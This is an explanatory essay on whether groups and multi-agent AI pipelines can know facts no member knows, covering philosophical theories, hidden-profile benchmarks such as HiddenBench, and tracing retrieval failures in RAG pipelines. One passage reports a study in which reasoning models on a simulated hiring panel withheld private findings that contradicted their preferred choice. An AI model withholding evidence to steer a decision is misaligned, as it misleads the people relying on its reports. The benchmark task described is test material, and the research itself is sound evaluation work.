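Lackey tests the same idea on an example she adapts from Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of the UN Population Commission are collecting data for a report. Each works alone and enters figures into a computer, which processes them all and produces results. One result is that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising. Nobody has seen this result, so the commission has produced an unowned answer, which the computer automatically sends to the *New York Times*. The newspaper reports it as coming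 from the commission.

Lackey doubts that sending the result was an action of the commission, since an automatic door opens when somebody walks up to it and nobody calls that an action. Her more serious objection is that the commission's supposed knowledge of the birth rate would have no connection with how it votes. If the members were asked to vote on more money for programmes for Latinos in the United States, they would vote no, because they have no evidence that this population is growing.

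Hiller and Randall accept that the members would vote no, but think that the link between knowledge and action needs qualifying. A person who knows an answer can still get it wrong when caught off guard, and nobody concludes that the person never knew it. So knowledge makes it rational to act only in a suitable setting, which for a group depends on how the group works. Asking the members for their opinions is the wrong way to draw on what this commission knows, and Hiller and Randall describe a better one. Before the figures are in, the members resolve that the commission will vote for the money if the birth rate is rising. The computer finds a rise, and an intern who hasn't seen the data presses the button. The commission has then acted sensibly on its finding, though nobody in it is aware of the finding.

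Povich answers the argument about Dr. N. in a similar way, by distinguishing acting on knowledge from merely acting in accordance with it. If officials approve a drug that depends on the forgotten result, their decision agrees with the result by luck. But suppose an automated system searches old papers for statistically sound results, finds Dr. N.'s, and passes it to another trusted system, which recommends developing the drug, and someone clicks "approve". Here the result helped cause the decision, and Povich thinks science has acted on what it knows.

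These replies show that a group can act sensibly on a finding that none of its members is aware of, but they don't settle whether the group knows the finding. Someone on Lackey's side could say that the commission's members knew only a conditional (if the rate is rising, we vote yes) and built a machine to check the condition, and that nobody, the commission included, ever knew the rate. Hiller and Randall say they are answering Lackey's objections, not proving their view from scratch. The disagreement is over whether information becomes a group's knowledge by properly guiding what the group does, or only when someone is convinced of it.

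### Whether any sailor knows where the ship is

Hiller and Randall also argue that Lackey's objection, if it worked, would work just as well against a real group, the crew of Hutchins's *Palau*. They write that no crew member knows the ship's location but the crew as a whole does, and that surveying the sailors about it would be useless. They describe the ship as a common motivation for the idea that a group can know what none of its members knows.

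Hutchins's own work doesn't support the view that no individual could know the ship's position. The plotter's job is to fix the position on the chart, and Bazerman notes in his review that the navigator and an assistant supervise the work and interpret the charts and logs. Once the pencil lines cross, at least these people can see where the ship was when the bearing takers took their sightings, and they have excellent reasons to believe it. According to Seifert and Hutchins, one person usually does all the navigation when the ship is away from land, which would be hard to explain if that view were right.

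These sources support a narrower conclusion. Near land, the calculations may be more than any one person can handle, so the plotter depends on other people's work and doesn't have all the grounds at first hand, but still knows the position. Plotters and navigators are also plausible operative members, so Lackey can accept the ship case without changing her account.

A better candidate on the *Palau* might be the division of labour that the crew settled into after the gyrocompass failed, since nobody had planned it. But a division of labour is a way of doing something, not a fact such as the ship's position. Vaesen's remark that the crew and its instruments together know how to enter the port has the same limitation.

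The case for group knowledge without a knowing member therefore rests largely on invented examples, although Bird suggests that the Large Hadron Collider may be a real one. Automated pipelines could supply more real examples. A pipeline that writes its answers into a database that only other programs read is in nearly the same situation as the commission's computer.

### Three police officers

Another of Lackey's examples is an undrawn conclusion. Officer A knows that Jimmy Smith, aged seven, has been missing since the morning. Officer B lives next door to the Smiths and saw Jimmy leave the house in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. Officer C, on patrol in a nearby neighbourhood, saw a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. None of the three has the others' information. Put together, the facts make it very likely that C saw Jimmy. (Courts face a version of this problem when they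 ask whether a company knew something that its employees knew only in pieces.)

Lackey thinks Bird has to say the police department knew, since its members could access the information. But a department that never made the connection seems not to have known. It should have known, and it may be to blame for not knowing, just as a person may be to blame for leaving an important envelope unopened. A theory that counts accessible information as knowledge can't distinguish what the department knew from what it should have known.

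Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and ‘Epistemic Explosion’*, agree that the department did not know, and conclude that accessibility was the wrong thing to look at. On their view, a group knows something only if its structure is designed to get at information of that general kind and is working properly. In their modified story, every officer has to send reports to a central computer, which combines them and prints a page when it has enough information on one missing child. A clerk takes the page to the mayor without looking at it. Now, they argue, the department does know, and people can hold it responsible if it fails to act. They then suppose that the computer breaks down and no officer notices. The department no longer knows, although every officer has the same thoughts as before, so what a group knows can't depend only on what is in its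 members' minds. They attribute this mainly to devices such as notebooks and computers, which can do part of a group's epistemic work.

Their view also allows a group to know something that no member could hold in mind. They imagine a Pi Society in which each of 1,000 people memorises a different 1,000-digit stretch of pi, and a sheet of paper lists the members in order. The society knows the first million digits, but it stops knowing them as soon as someone destroys the paper, whether or not anyone notices.

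Two groups with the same information may therefore know different things. Hiller and Randall agree with Bird that science can know what is in a forgotten paper, because scientists publish and index papers so that others can find them later. But if police officers search an archive only when a particular case calls for it, the department doesn't know an old clue stored there, even if the clue is just as easy to find. The department isn't organised to build its knowledge from the archive. Bird's position is similar. Near the end of the 2010 paper, Bird writes that what matters is whether information can play a role in the group's decisions, and that accessibility is only the usual means to that.

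The requirement that the structure be working also keeps a lucky guess from counting as knowledge. Read literally, Bird's conditions require only that a group have mechanisms whose function is to promote truth. A pipeline with a verifier has such a mechanism even on a run in which the verifier lets a guess through. Hiller and Randall, by contrast, can say that the pipeline didn't know on that run.

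### Pritchard's burden of proof

In *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, Pritchard (2022) questions whether we need to attribute knowledge to the group at all. On this account, a person knows something when getting it right is due, to a significant degree, to that person's own cognitive skill, even if other people contribute a great deal. A scientist who relies on a colleague's calibration readings can know that they are correct, as long as the scientist has good reason to trust the colleague and would notice obvious errors. Pritchard calls this socially facilitated knowledge. If the two have worked together so closely and for so long that the collaboration is as seamless as the scientist's own thinking, the colleague becomes part of the scientist's cognitive process, and the knowledge is socially extended. Even then, it normally belongs to the individual scientist. Pritchard speaks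 of distributed knowledge only where the success belongs to the team itself and we can't break it down into what the members know.

Logicians also use the term "distributed knowledge," but in a sense nearly opposite to Pritchard's. In logic, a group has distributed knowledge of something if it follows from the members' combined information, whatever the members do with that information. In Pritchard's sense, there has to be a group agent distinct from its members, and that agent has to have beliefs, because knowing something involves believing it.

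Pritchard leaves open whether this ever happens, but thinks that anyone who believes it does has to show that the weaker kinds of knowledge can't explain the case. The sociologist Knorr-Cetina studied very large physics experiments in which, she argues, no individual has overall responsibility and a complicated grid of meetings coordinates the work. Pritchard sees why people describe such an experiment as a knower, but finds it natural enough to speak of many physicists who depend heavily on one another. The philosopher K. Brad Wray adds that when a member of a research team turns out to have falsified evidence, the others insist that person alone is responsible, and it soon becomes clear who was responsible for what.

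The ship's plotter has reason to trust the bearing takers and is well placed to notice their errors, so the plotter fits the modest end of Pritchard's scale.

### A pipeline with nobody inside

These philosophers write about groups of people who use devices, not chains of AI components, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the conditions they give. Suppose the pipeline runs overnight and writes its answers to legal questions into a database, where other programs use them and no person reads them.

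| Theory | Lost fact: Price's eight years | Undrawn conclusion: nothing opens both files | Unowned answer: a line of code prints "Price" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge in logic | Known | Known | Known |
| Giere | Not known | Not known | Not known until a person accepts it on good grounds |
| Bird | Arguable | Not known, unless accessibility is enough | Known |
| Hiller and Randall | Arguable | Not known | Known, if the pipeline was built for such questions and was working |
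| Lackey | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Pritchard | No group knowledge | No group knowledge | No group knowledge without proof of a group agent |

The easiest case to settle is the one in which the pipeline has enough information to reach a conclusion but never draws it. Outside logic, this counts as knowledge only on the reading of Bird that Lackey attacks. An engineer who says that such a pipeline "knew all along" can fairly mean only that it had enough information.

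The lost fact is a harder case for Bird and for Hiller and Randall, because a document store resembles a library of journals more than a police archive. The designers built the pipeline to search the store for every question, and a simpler question would probably have brought up Price's sentence. One could say that the pipeline knew the sentence but failed to recall it, like a person caught off guard, or that the structure wasn't working properly on this question, so the pipeline didn't know. Hiller and Randall's theory doesn't settle which description is right, because it doesn't specify how often a structure may fail and still count as working.

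The theories disagree mainly about the unowned answer. Bird's conditions are the easiest for a pipeline to meet. The pipeline's answers are statements, its reranker and verifier exist to make them more likely to be true, and other programs act on them. It is unclear whether the programs' use of the answers counts as "social" action when no society is involved, but further processing by the same system also satisfies the condition. Giere would count the answer as only data. On his view, if a lawyer later reads the answer and has good reason to trust the way the pipeline produced it, the lawyer knows that Price got longer, and the pipeline is like the telescope.

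Whether a pipeline knows something often doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs. Giere counts only humans as knowers, so beliefs in a model would not change his verdict unless he gave up that restriction. Bird's account and Hiller and Randall's don't require any member of a group to believe a fact for the group to know it. Even for Lackey and Pritchard, the question makes no difference in many cases. If no component has drawn a conclusion, nothing in the team represents it, so no model there could believe it. If a line of code prints a name, the code can't plausibly be said to believe anything either.

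The issue matters if the engineer replaces the line of code with a generator that reads both files and writes that Price got the longer sentence. If models can have justified beliefs, the generator may well have one here. It also settles the answer, so it is the most likely operative member, and by Lackey's standard the pipeline would know. Pritchard could say that the generator knows from the subagents' reports, as the scientist knows the calibration readings, and that there is still no need for a group agent. If models can't have beliefs, the generator is in the same position as the line of code, and both philosophers' views imply that nothing in the pipeline knows who got the longer sentence. Hiller and Randall allow that a computer might be a member of the group in its own right, but they doubt that a printout could be an agent and admit that the line is hard to draw.

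Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, indicates what a demanding notion of belief would involve. Ludwig reserves the term "cognitive process" for changes in states with original intentionality, meaning states that are about something in their own right and not just because someone treats them that way. The words in a court file are about Price only because people read them that way. Philosophers disagree about whether the states inside a language model have original intentionality. Ludwig's definition of distributed cognition also requires several agents who are intentionally working on a problem together, so a pipeline of rules and search indexes would not count as distributed cognition.

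Ludwig discusses a case much like the hospital router that happens to keep patients' names in the building. People who cross a campus lawn tend to follow the tracks of earlier walkers, and the resulting network of paths can come close to the shortest one that connects the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, and none of the walkers knows they are solving it. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, whose arguments Ludwig attacks, count this as problem solving by the group. Ludwig replies that talk of a group solving a problem requires only that several agents brought about the result, not that they make up a further agent.

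Whoever is right about the lawn, the hospital's pipeline would not count as knowing a confidentiality rule under any of the theories in the table. Its behaviour follows a regular pattern, but the rule is not among the statements it produces, nobody in it believes the rule, and the engineers designed the routing to save money. The rule isn't distributed knowledge in the logical sense either, since no component has any information about what the hospital permits.

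For other facts, Povich's distinction suggests a test that doesn't depend on choosing a theory. An engineer can change the fact in the source and run the pipeline again. If the engineer edits the judgment so that Price gets two years instead of eight and the team's answer changes to "Torres", then the answer depends on the file. If it is still "Price", the original answer merely agreed with the file, perhaps because a model had learned about the case in training. This test would be hard to run on a UN commission, but it takes minutes on a pipeline. Because a model's output can vary between runs on the same input, the engineer should run both versions several times and try more than one new value.

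## Testing whether facts held by separate agents are combined

Editing a source document shows whether an answer depends on one fact, but not whether several agents would combine their facts when none has enough information to answer alone. Social psychologists have had a test of this for human groups since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile.

In a hidden-profile task, everyone in a group receives the same background facts, and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. The background facts make a wrong option look best, and the members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts. The group has enough information to find the right answer (in logic, the answer is distributed knowledge), so a wrong answer can't be due to missing information.

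Groups of people often fail to combine facts that their members hold separately. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 25 years of studies on this problem in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that such groups talked far more about shared facts than about private ones, and reached the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact, as Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience*.

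Probability partly explains why groups mention shared facts more often than private ones. If each of four members independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact known to only one member comes up with probability 0.3, while a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76.

### The evacuation task

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a benchmark for AI agents. In one task, four agents play community leaders who must evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill after heavy rain.

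All four agents know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. They know that West City's hotels have supplies ready and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the trails. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

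| Agent | Private fact | On its own | Combined with another agent's fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still open | With agent 2's fact, the bridge is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | The river will rise, but perhaps not far enough to matter | With agent 1's fact, West City is out |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Nothing is wrong with East Town | With agent 4's fact, the fire is on the tunnel route |
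| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | There is a fire somewhere | With agent 3's fact, East Town is out |

That leaves North Hill, because the mudslide blocked the trails but not the driveway. If any private fact goes unshared, one of the wrong options remains open. An agent that only says "I prefer East Town" gives the others no facts they can use.

### Getting into the benchmark

Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks. They then ran GPT-4.1 agents on each task, ten sessions per condition, and recorded what the agents chose before any discussion. To be included, a task had to meet two conditions. Agents given every fact had to choose correctly at least 80% of the time, which shows that the model can do the reasoning. Agents given only the shared facts and their own private fact had to choose correctly at most 20% of the time, which shows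 that one agent can't reliably solve the task alone. Fifty-seven tasks passed, and three handwritten tasks and five from earlier human studies brought the total to 65.

The main comparison is between agents after a discussion and a single agent that had all the facts from the start. Li and colleagues made this comparison for 15 models and, on the three handwritten tasks, for people. The people worked in groups of four, chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

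| | Own share only, before discussion | Own share, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

People scored lower than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts, but higher when they had to pool them. Before discussion, every model did worse than random guessing among three options, so the facts all agents held were misleading, as intended. Since GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%, at least one of the handwritten tasks would have failed the 80% threshold.

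Models that reasoned well did not always work well in groups. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when it had all the facts, and discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's score. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It added 35 points for groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, 25 for groups of four and less than one for groups of seven. Li and colleagues say that results worsen with scale. This is a fair warning, but the results for groups of five, six and seven rest on five tasks each, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Larger groups also have more private facts to share, so the task itself gets harder.

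### Agents that can combine facts but don't ask for them

Li and colleagues then varied the length of the discussion and the agents' instructions. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem, as GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three handwritten tasks peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13% at 20. Its accuracy stayed between 20% and 24% when the agents were told to cooperate, but rose to 37% when they were told that their information might differ and to 47% when they were told to share everything. When one of the four agents was told to dissent, GPT-4.1 improved from 23% to 49%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 89% to 31%.

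In the most informative experiment, the software attached everything an agent knew to its first message, so the agents no longer decided what to share. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4% to 93% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 98%. In a separate run, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round, but it could only repeat what the agents had already said. With these summaries, GPT-4.1 reached just 24%, though Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 71%.

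Li and colleagues conclude that agents can integrate facts once someone states them, but don't consider that others might know facts they haven't mentioned. The transcripts fit this conclusion. Agents from the better models made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me" and asked for missing facts, while agents from weaker models agreed on East Town before sharing their private facts.

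Two features of the setup probably contributed. Nobody told the agents that their briefings differed, and their instructions limited each message to one or two sentences. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same briefing has little reason to mention the dam in so short a message.

Li and colleagues tried a remedy in which, in each of two rounds, every agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. Accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4% to 74% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The starting points are suspiciously low, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% after ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

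### Newer models

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, found that the gap persists with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model newer than those Li and colleagues tested. They ran HiddenBench with four copies of the model. The agents solved 68.8% of the tasks after a two-round debate, and 95.9% when they instead passed on their private facts. A single agent with every fact and as many tokens as the whole team solved 94.2%. Passing on facts also took less compute than debating.

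He and colleagues explain that the debaters' messages contained conclusions drawn from partial facts, and the readers adopted those conclusions without seeing the facts. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show how much information this can lose even when every agent reasons perfectly. For example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing from each other's reports, but they could determine whether the two match by sharing the connector types.

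The information lost by sending probabilities in place of observations is

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P*)

where Y is the true outcome, U is everything the agents observed privately, S is what they all know, and P* is the set of exact probabilities they would report. I is mutual information, here the amount that the observations would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already had the reports. In the connector case it is log 2, or one bit, which is the entire answer. In a larger version of the task, Chu and Shen combined the agents' probabilities by the best available formula and got 44 of 60 cases right. Sending the specifications themselves to a reader got all 60.

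Agents may also choose which facts to reveal. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as agents on a hiring panel. The panel's shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and in each round an agent could disclose one of its private findings. Models that reason before answering tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. The prompt told every agent which findings only it had, so not knowing that the others lacked them can't fully explain the withholding.

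They also worked out when a correct minority can win a discussion. Let c be how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a how often its private answer moves along with it. (The researchers got private answers by asking the agent separately and telling it that nobody else would see the reply.) Let γ be the net rate at which agents who see disagreement move to the correct answer. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, so discussion can overturn a wrong majority only when

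c < γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for instance, the limit is about 0.55. On HiddenBench and the hiring task, discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit. But the formula accounts only for answers, not evidence, and it underestimated how often a team recovered after a member revealed a hidden clue.

### Steering the discussion

Babu and colleagues built a controller, Consilience, that decides what should happen after each message. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length, and premature agreement. It then challenges the leading answer, asks for clarification of a disagreement, asks for new evidence, or asks an agent that has said little for its most telling facts. Challenges and requests for clarification go to the agent whose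 view differs most from the group's, and the other two requests go to the agent that has spoken least.

Before the controller's chosen move takes effect, the software tries every available move from the same point in the discussion and scores the results. If the chosen move scores below the best one by more than a threshold, the software replaces it. Babu and colleagues set the threshold from earlier runs and prove that, in any given round, the controller's own choice has at least a preset probability of scoring within that threshold of the best move.

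Averaged over 12 models, the best version scored 83% on HiddenBench, 13 points above a single agent with all the facts. Agents that simply took turns scored 26%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newer models, scored 43% with turn-taking, 100% with the best version, and 95% when it got every fact at once.

The proof covers only one move at a time and the controller's own score for the discussion, not whether the final answer is right. Trying out every move also multiplies the number of model calls. Trying out and checking moves may not be what helps, because a controller with fixed rules did best on average, and did about as well (84%, over 15 models) without the checking step. Removing the move that draws out quiet agents hurt accuracy most. Asking for a "previously unshared" fact also reveals that others may lack some information, a hint that HiddenBench deliberately omits.

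A team can score well on HiddenBench just by trusting facts that only a few agents mention. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the private facts from the benchmark's tasks, and it got 91% right. It got 6% with only the shared facts and about 70% with all the facts. The researchers also built another set of tasks in which helpful and misleading facts are each sometimes shared and sometimes private. On those tasks, a rule that kept the rarest facts did no better on average than a random choice.

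These newer results come mostly from open-weight and smaller commercial models, so they don't settle how teams of the strongest commercial models would do in an ordinary discussion.

### Running the test on one's own pipeline

The two subagents that read the Price and Torres judgments would make a poor test, because each can see that it has only one of the two sentences and no fact they share favours a wrong answer. A useful task needs a plausible wrong answer that the agents could agree on.

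1. Write tasks from the pipeline's real work. Each needs at least three options, shared facts that favour a wrong one, and one private fact per agent. Li and colleagues' instructions for writing tasks contain three checks. Each agent's share alone should point to the wrong option, all the facts together should leave only the right one, and taking away any private fact should make the answer uncertain again.
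2. Run each agent alone on its share, about ten times. Drop tasks that the agents solve more than 20% of the time.
3. Give one agent every fact, using the same model and as many tokens as the whole team gets. Set aside tasks it solves less than 80% of the time, because failures on those may be failures of reasoning.
4. Run the pipeline as it normally works, with its usual prompts, router and message limits, and save every message.
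5. Run it again, but have the software paste all the private facts, word for word, into the input of the component that gives the final answer.
6. For each run in step 4, list which private facts reached that component.
7. Add tasks in which the shared facts are right and the private ones mislead, and score them separately. Otherwise a pipeline that always trusts the rarest fact will pass.

| One agent with every fact | Pipeline with the facts pasted in | Pipeline as built | Likely cause |
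|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The model can't do the reasoning, or the task is faulty |
| High | High | Low | The agents didn't state the facts, or the facts got lost on the way |
| High | Low | Low | The last component has the facts but doesn't use them properly |
| High | High | High | The pipeline combines facts on tasks like these |

The outcome in the third row does occur. He et al. found a case in which another agent's argument misled an agent that held every fact. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a reader with the complete data in its input got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 when allowed to reason for longer. So before replacing the model, it's worth letting it reason for longer and removing the agents' opinions from its prompt.

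Step 6 allows a finer measurement, which Mansuri and colleagues used in their study. The pooling rate is the share of rounds in which the agents have disclosed enough to settle the answer, and the utilization rate is how often the team is then right. Teams are almost never right without enough evidence, so

accuracy ≈ pooling rate × utilization rate

A pipeline that pools enough facts in 50% of its runs and answers correctly in 90% of those scores about 45%, the same as one that pools enough in 90% and answers correctly in half of those. Fixing poor pooling means changing what the agents ask and send, while fixing poor use of the pooled facts means improving the component that answers. In the hiring task, the weaker GPT-4o-mini pooled more facts than the reasoning models but used them less well, and it gained more from discussion.

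### What a pass or a failure shows about knowing

If the pipeline fails and the single agent with every fact succeeds, the pipeline is like the police department in the Jimmy Smith case. The failure comes from how the pipeline shares information and not necessarily from its models, since the same models may succeed once the software gives them the facts.

A pass shows that the pipeline can reach conclusions no agent could have reached from its own share of the facts. A high pass rate is also good evidence that the pipeline's structure is working, as Hiller and Randall require. But it isn't evidence that a group can know what no member knows, because in HiddenBench every agent reads the whole discussion. Once the four private facts have been shared, each agent can work out by itself that North Hill is the place to go. Even Lackey could accept that such a team knows this, provided that a model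 can have justified beliefs.

A correct answer is also weak evidence that the rest of the pipeline's information is correct. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents medical questions and planted false information among the evidence. On questions that could be answered from the shared information alone, GPT-5 teams answered 86% correctly but scored only 33% when asked to reconstruct the true facts of the case. Splitting reliable information among the agents, with nothing false added, lowered the reconstruction score by about a third but answer accuracy by only 7% to 12%. When a team's account of a patient contained errors, 43% of the broader treatment plans that models then wrote from it were inconsistent with plans written from the correct account. One way to catch such errors is to ask the pipeline several questions that together depend on every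 pooled fact.

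## Tracing a fact that was retrieved but missing from the answer

Facts go missing in a hidden-profile test because agents don't mention them, but in a retrieval pipeline a component drops them, and a full trace shows which one. The question about Price and Torres is a good case to practise on because the answer itself suggests the wrong place to look.

The generator's remark that the context didn't mention Price's sentence was true of the five chunks in its prompt. But the user never sees those chunks and will probably take "context" to mean the court judgments. In that sense the remark is false, since the judgment gives Price eight years in a passage the retriever had found. An engineer who believed the remark would search the document collection for a gap that isn't there.

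Leung and colleagues publish two more questions about pairs of defendants. In all three cases, the answer reports four years for one defendant and no sentence for the other, but the fault is in a different place each time.

| Defendants | Correct sentences | What the answer said | Where the pipeline lost the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Torres | 8 and 4 years | Torres got four years | The retriever found it and the cut after reranking removed it |
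| Cooper and Nelson | 4 and 3 years | Cooper got four years | The retriever found chunks on both cases, but not the one with Nelson's sentence |
| Ruiz and Ward | 5 and 4 years | Ward got four years and Ruiz may appeal within 30 days | The generator mixed up facts about the two defendants |

Passing all eight chunks to the generator would probably fix the answer about Price, but it would not help with Nelson, whose sentence was not in any of them.

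### Recall at each stage

Recall is the share of the needed items that a search or filter lets through. Let G be the set of gold chunks (the ones that together contain what the answer needs), R the chunks that the retriever returned, and C the chunks that reached the generator. Then

retriever recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|

context recall = |G ∩ C| / |G|

For Price and Torres, G has two chunks, one for each sentence. The retriever returned both, so its recall was 2/2, or 1. Only Torres's chunk reached the generator, so context recall was 1/2, or 0.5. The drop from 1 to 0.5 means Price's chunk was lost between the retriever and the generator.

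Average recall can mislead. Suppose each of 100 questions needs two chunks. A pipeline that finds both chunks for 50 questions and neither for the rest has an average recall of 0.5 and can answer 50 questions. A pipeline that finds exactly one chunk for every question has the same average recall but doesn't have the full evidence for any question.

Plain similarity search tends to retrieve some of the required facts but not all of them. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used news questions that each require two to four facts from different articles. The top ten chunks contained at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but all the required facts for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten retrieved chunks and 86% when it received every relevant article in full, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones.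 For comparison questions such as the one about Price, the most useful measure is therefore the share of questions with a recall of 1.

### Working backwards from the answer

Leung and colleagues built RAGEC, a classifier that assigns each wrong answer to a stage of the pipeline, starting at the generator and working back. It matched human labels 57.8% of the time. A forward version, which asked a language model about each stage in turn, matched them 47.5% of the time. It never identified a chunking error correctly, because it is hard to tell whether a chunk boundary did any harm without knowing what happened afterwards. Asking a model to choose among all the error types at once matched human labels 41.1% of the time.

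The backward procedure has five steps.

1. Find the gold chunks. A language model receives the question, the correct answer and every chunk of the right documents, and lists the chunks that the answer needs. It does this ten times, and a chunk counts as gold if it is on more than eight of the lists.
2. Check the generator's context. If it contains more than half of the gold chunks, the error belongs to the generator. So does any error on a question without gold chunks, since the question is probably unanswerable and the generator should have declined.
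3. Check the reranker. If the cut removed a gold chunk that the retriever had found, the error belongs to the reranker.
4. Check the gold chunks themselves. A model lists the concepts in the question and looks for each one in the gold chunks. If it finds fewer than 80% of them, the error belongs to chunking.
5. Assign any remaining error to the retriever.

In the Price case, the generator had one of two gold chunks. That is not more than half, so the procedure moves on to step 3. The cut removed Price's chunk, so the procedure assigns the error to the reranker, as Leung and colleagues do.

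Neighbouring chunks share 25 tokens, so Torres's sentence could easily appear in two of them. If both had reached the generator, it would have had two of the three gold chunks, or 67%, and step 2 would have assigned the error to the generator instead. The same fact would still be missing, and the answer might be the same. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a similar cascade of checks that requires 70% of the evidence, and by that standard the generator would still have had too little. The cut-offs disagree because both count pieces of text. Counting facts avoids the problem, because the generator had only one of the two facts the comparison needs, however many chunks repeated it.

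Step 4 works well on the question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The question contains two concepts, the Philippines and typhoons, but the chunk with the answer calls the Philippines only "the country". The chunk therefore covers 50% of the concepts, below the 80% threshold, so this is a chunking error.

Agents that write their own search queries need one more check. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a diagnosis that first checks whether the agent had sufficient evidence. If it did not, the diagnosis then checks whether the agent issued at least one valid query. If so, the retriever failed. Otherwise, the agent's reasoning misdirected the search.

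### Sixteen types of error, before and after a repair

Leung and colleagues ran their pipeline on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic judge marked 832 answers as wrong. The classifier assigned each error to a stage, then to a type within that stage, each time taking the most common of ten verdicts.

They then repaired the pipeline. Most chunking errors came from cuts in awkward places, so they split documents between sentences instead of at fixed lengths. They also increased the number of chunks the retriever returned and the number that reached the generator. The table gives the classifier's counts for both versions.

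| Stage (errors before and after) | Error type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking (239, 88) | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense alone | 0 | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Chunks mix several topics | 32 | 10 |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a passage from the words that explain it | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval (262, 130) | Missed retrieval | The search misses relevant chunks | 229 | 122 |
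| | Low relevance | The chunks are only loosely related to the question | 33 | 8 |
| | Semantic drift | The chunks match keywords but not the intent | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking (59, 28) | Low recall | The reranker places a needed chunk too low | 53 | 28 |
| | Low precision | The reranker places irrelevant chunks too high | 6 | 0 |
| Generation (272, 288) | Abstention failure | The generator answers when it should decline | 6 | 5 |
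| | Fabricated content | The answer contains unsupported information | 34 | 53 |
| | Parametric overreliance | The answer draws on training instead of the documents | 4 | 0 |
| | Incomplete answer | The answer omits critical details | 17 | 26 |
| | Misinterpretation | The generator misuses the text | 178 | 164 |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but off the question | 14 | 8 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The answer confuses dates or their order | 3 | 13 |
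| | Numerical error | The answer gets a figure or a calculation wrong | 16 | 19 |
| Total | | | 832 | 534 |

The repair raised the share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%. Fabrication, which is what people usually mean by AI hallucination, accounted for only 34 of the original 832 errors.

The mix of errors will differ for other pipelines and document collections. On a set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier assigned 76% of errors to the generator and none to chunking, because people had prepared the passages by hand. The reranker's share was 31% on Chinese questions, compared with 7% on similar English ones. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports that, of 200 errors in a different system, 32.5% were retrieval failures and 31% were flawed answers that the generator gave despite having the right evidence.

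### How far to trust the labels

To check the classifier, Leung and colleagues annotated 406 of the 832 responses by hand and confirmed that 377 were wrong. The classifier and the annotators named the same stage for 218 of those 377 (57.8%).

| Annotators' label | Classifier: chunking | Classifier: retrieval | Classifier: reranking | Classifier: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
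| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

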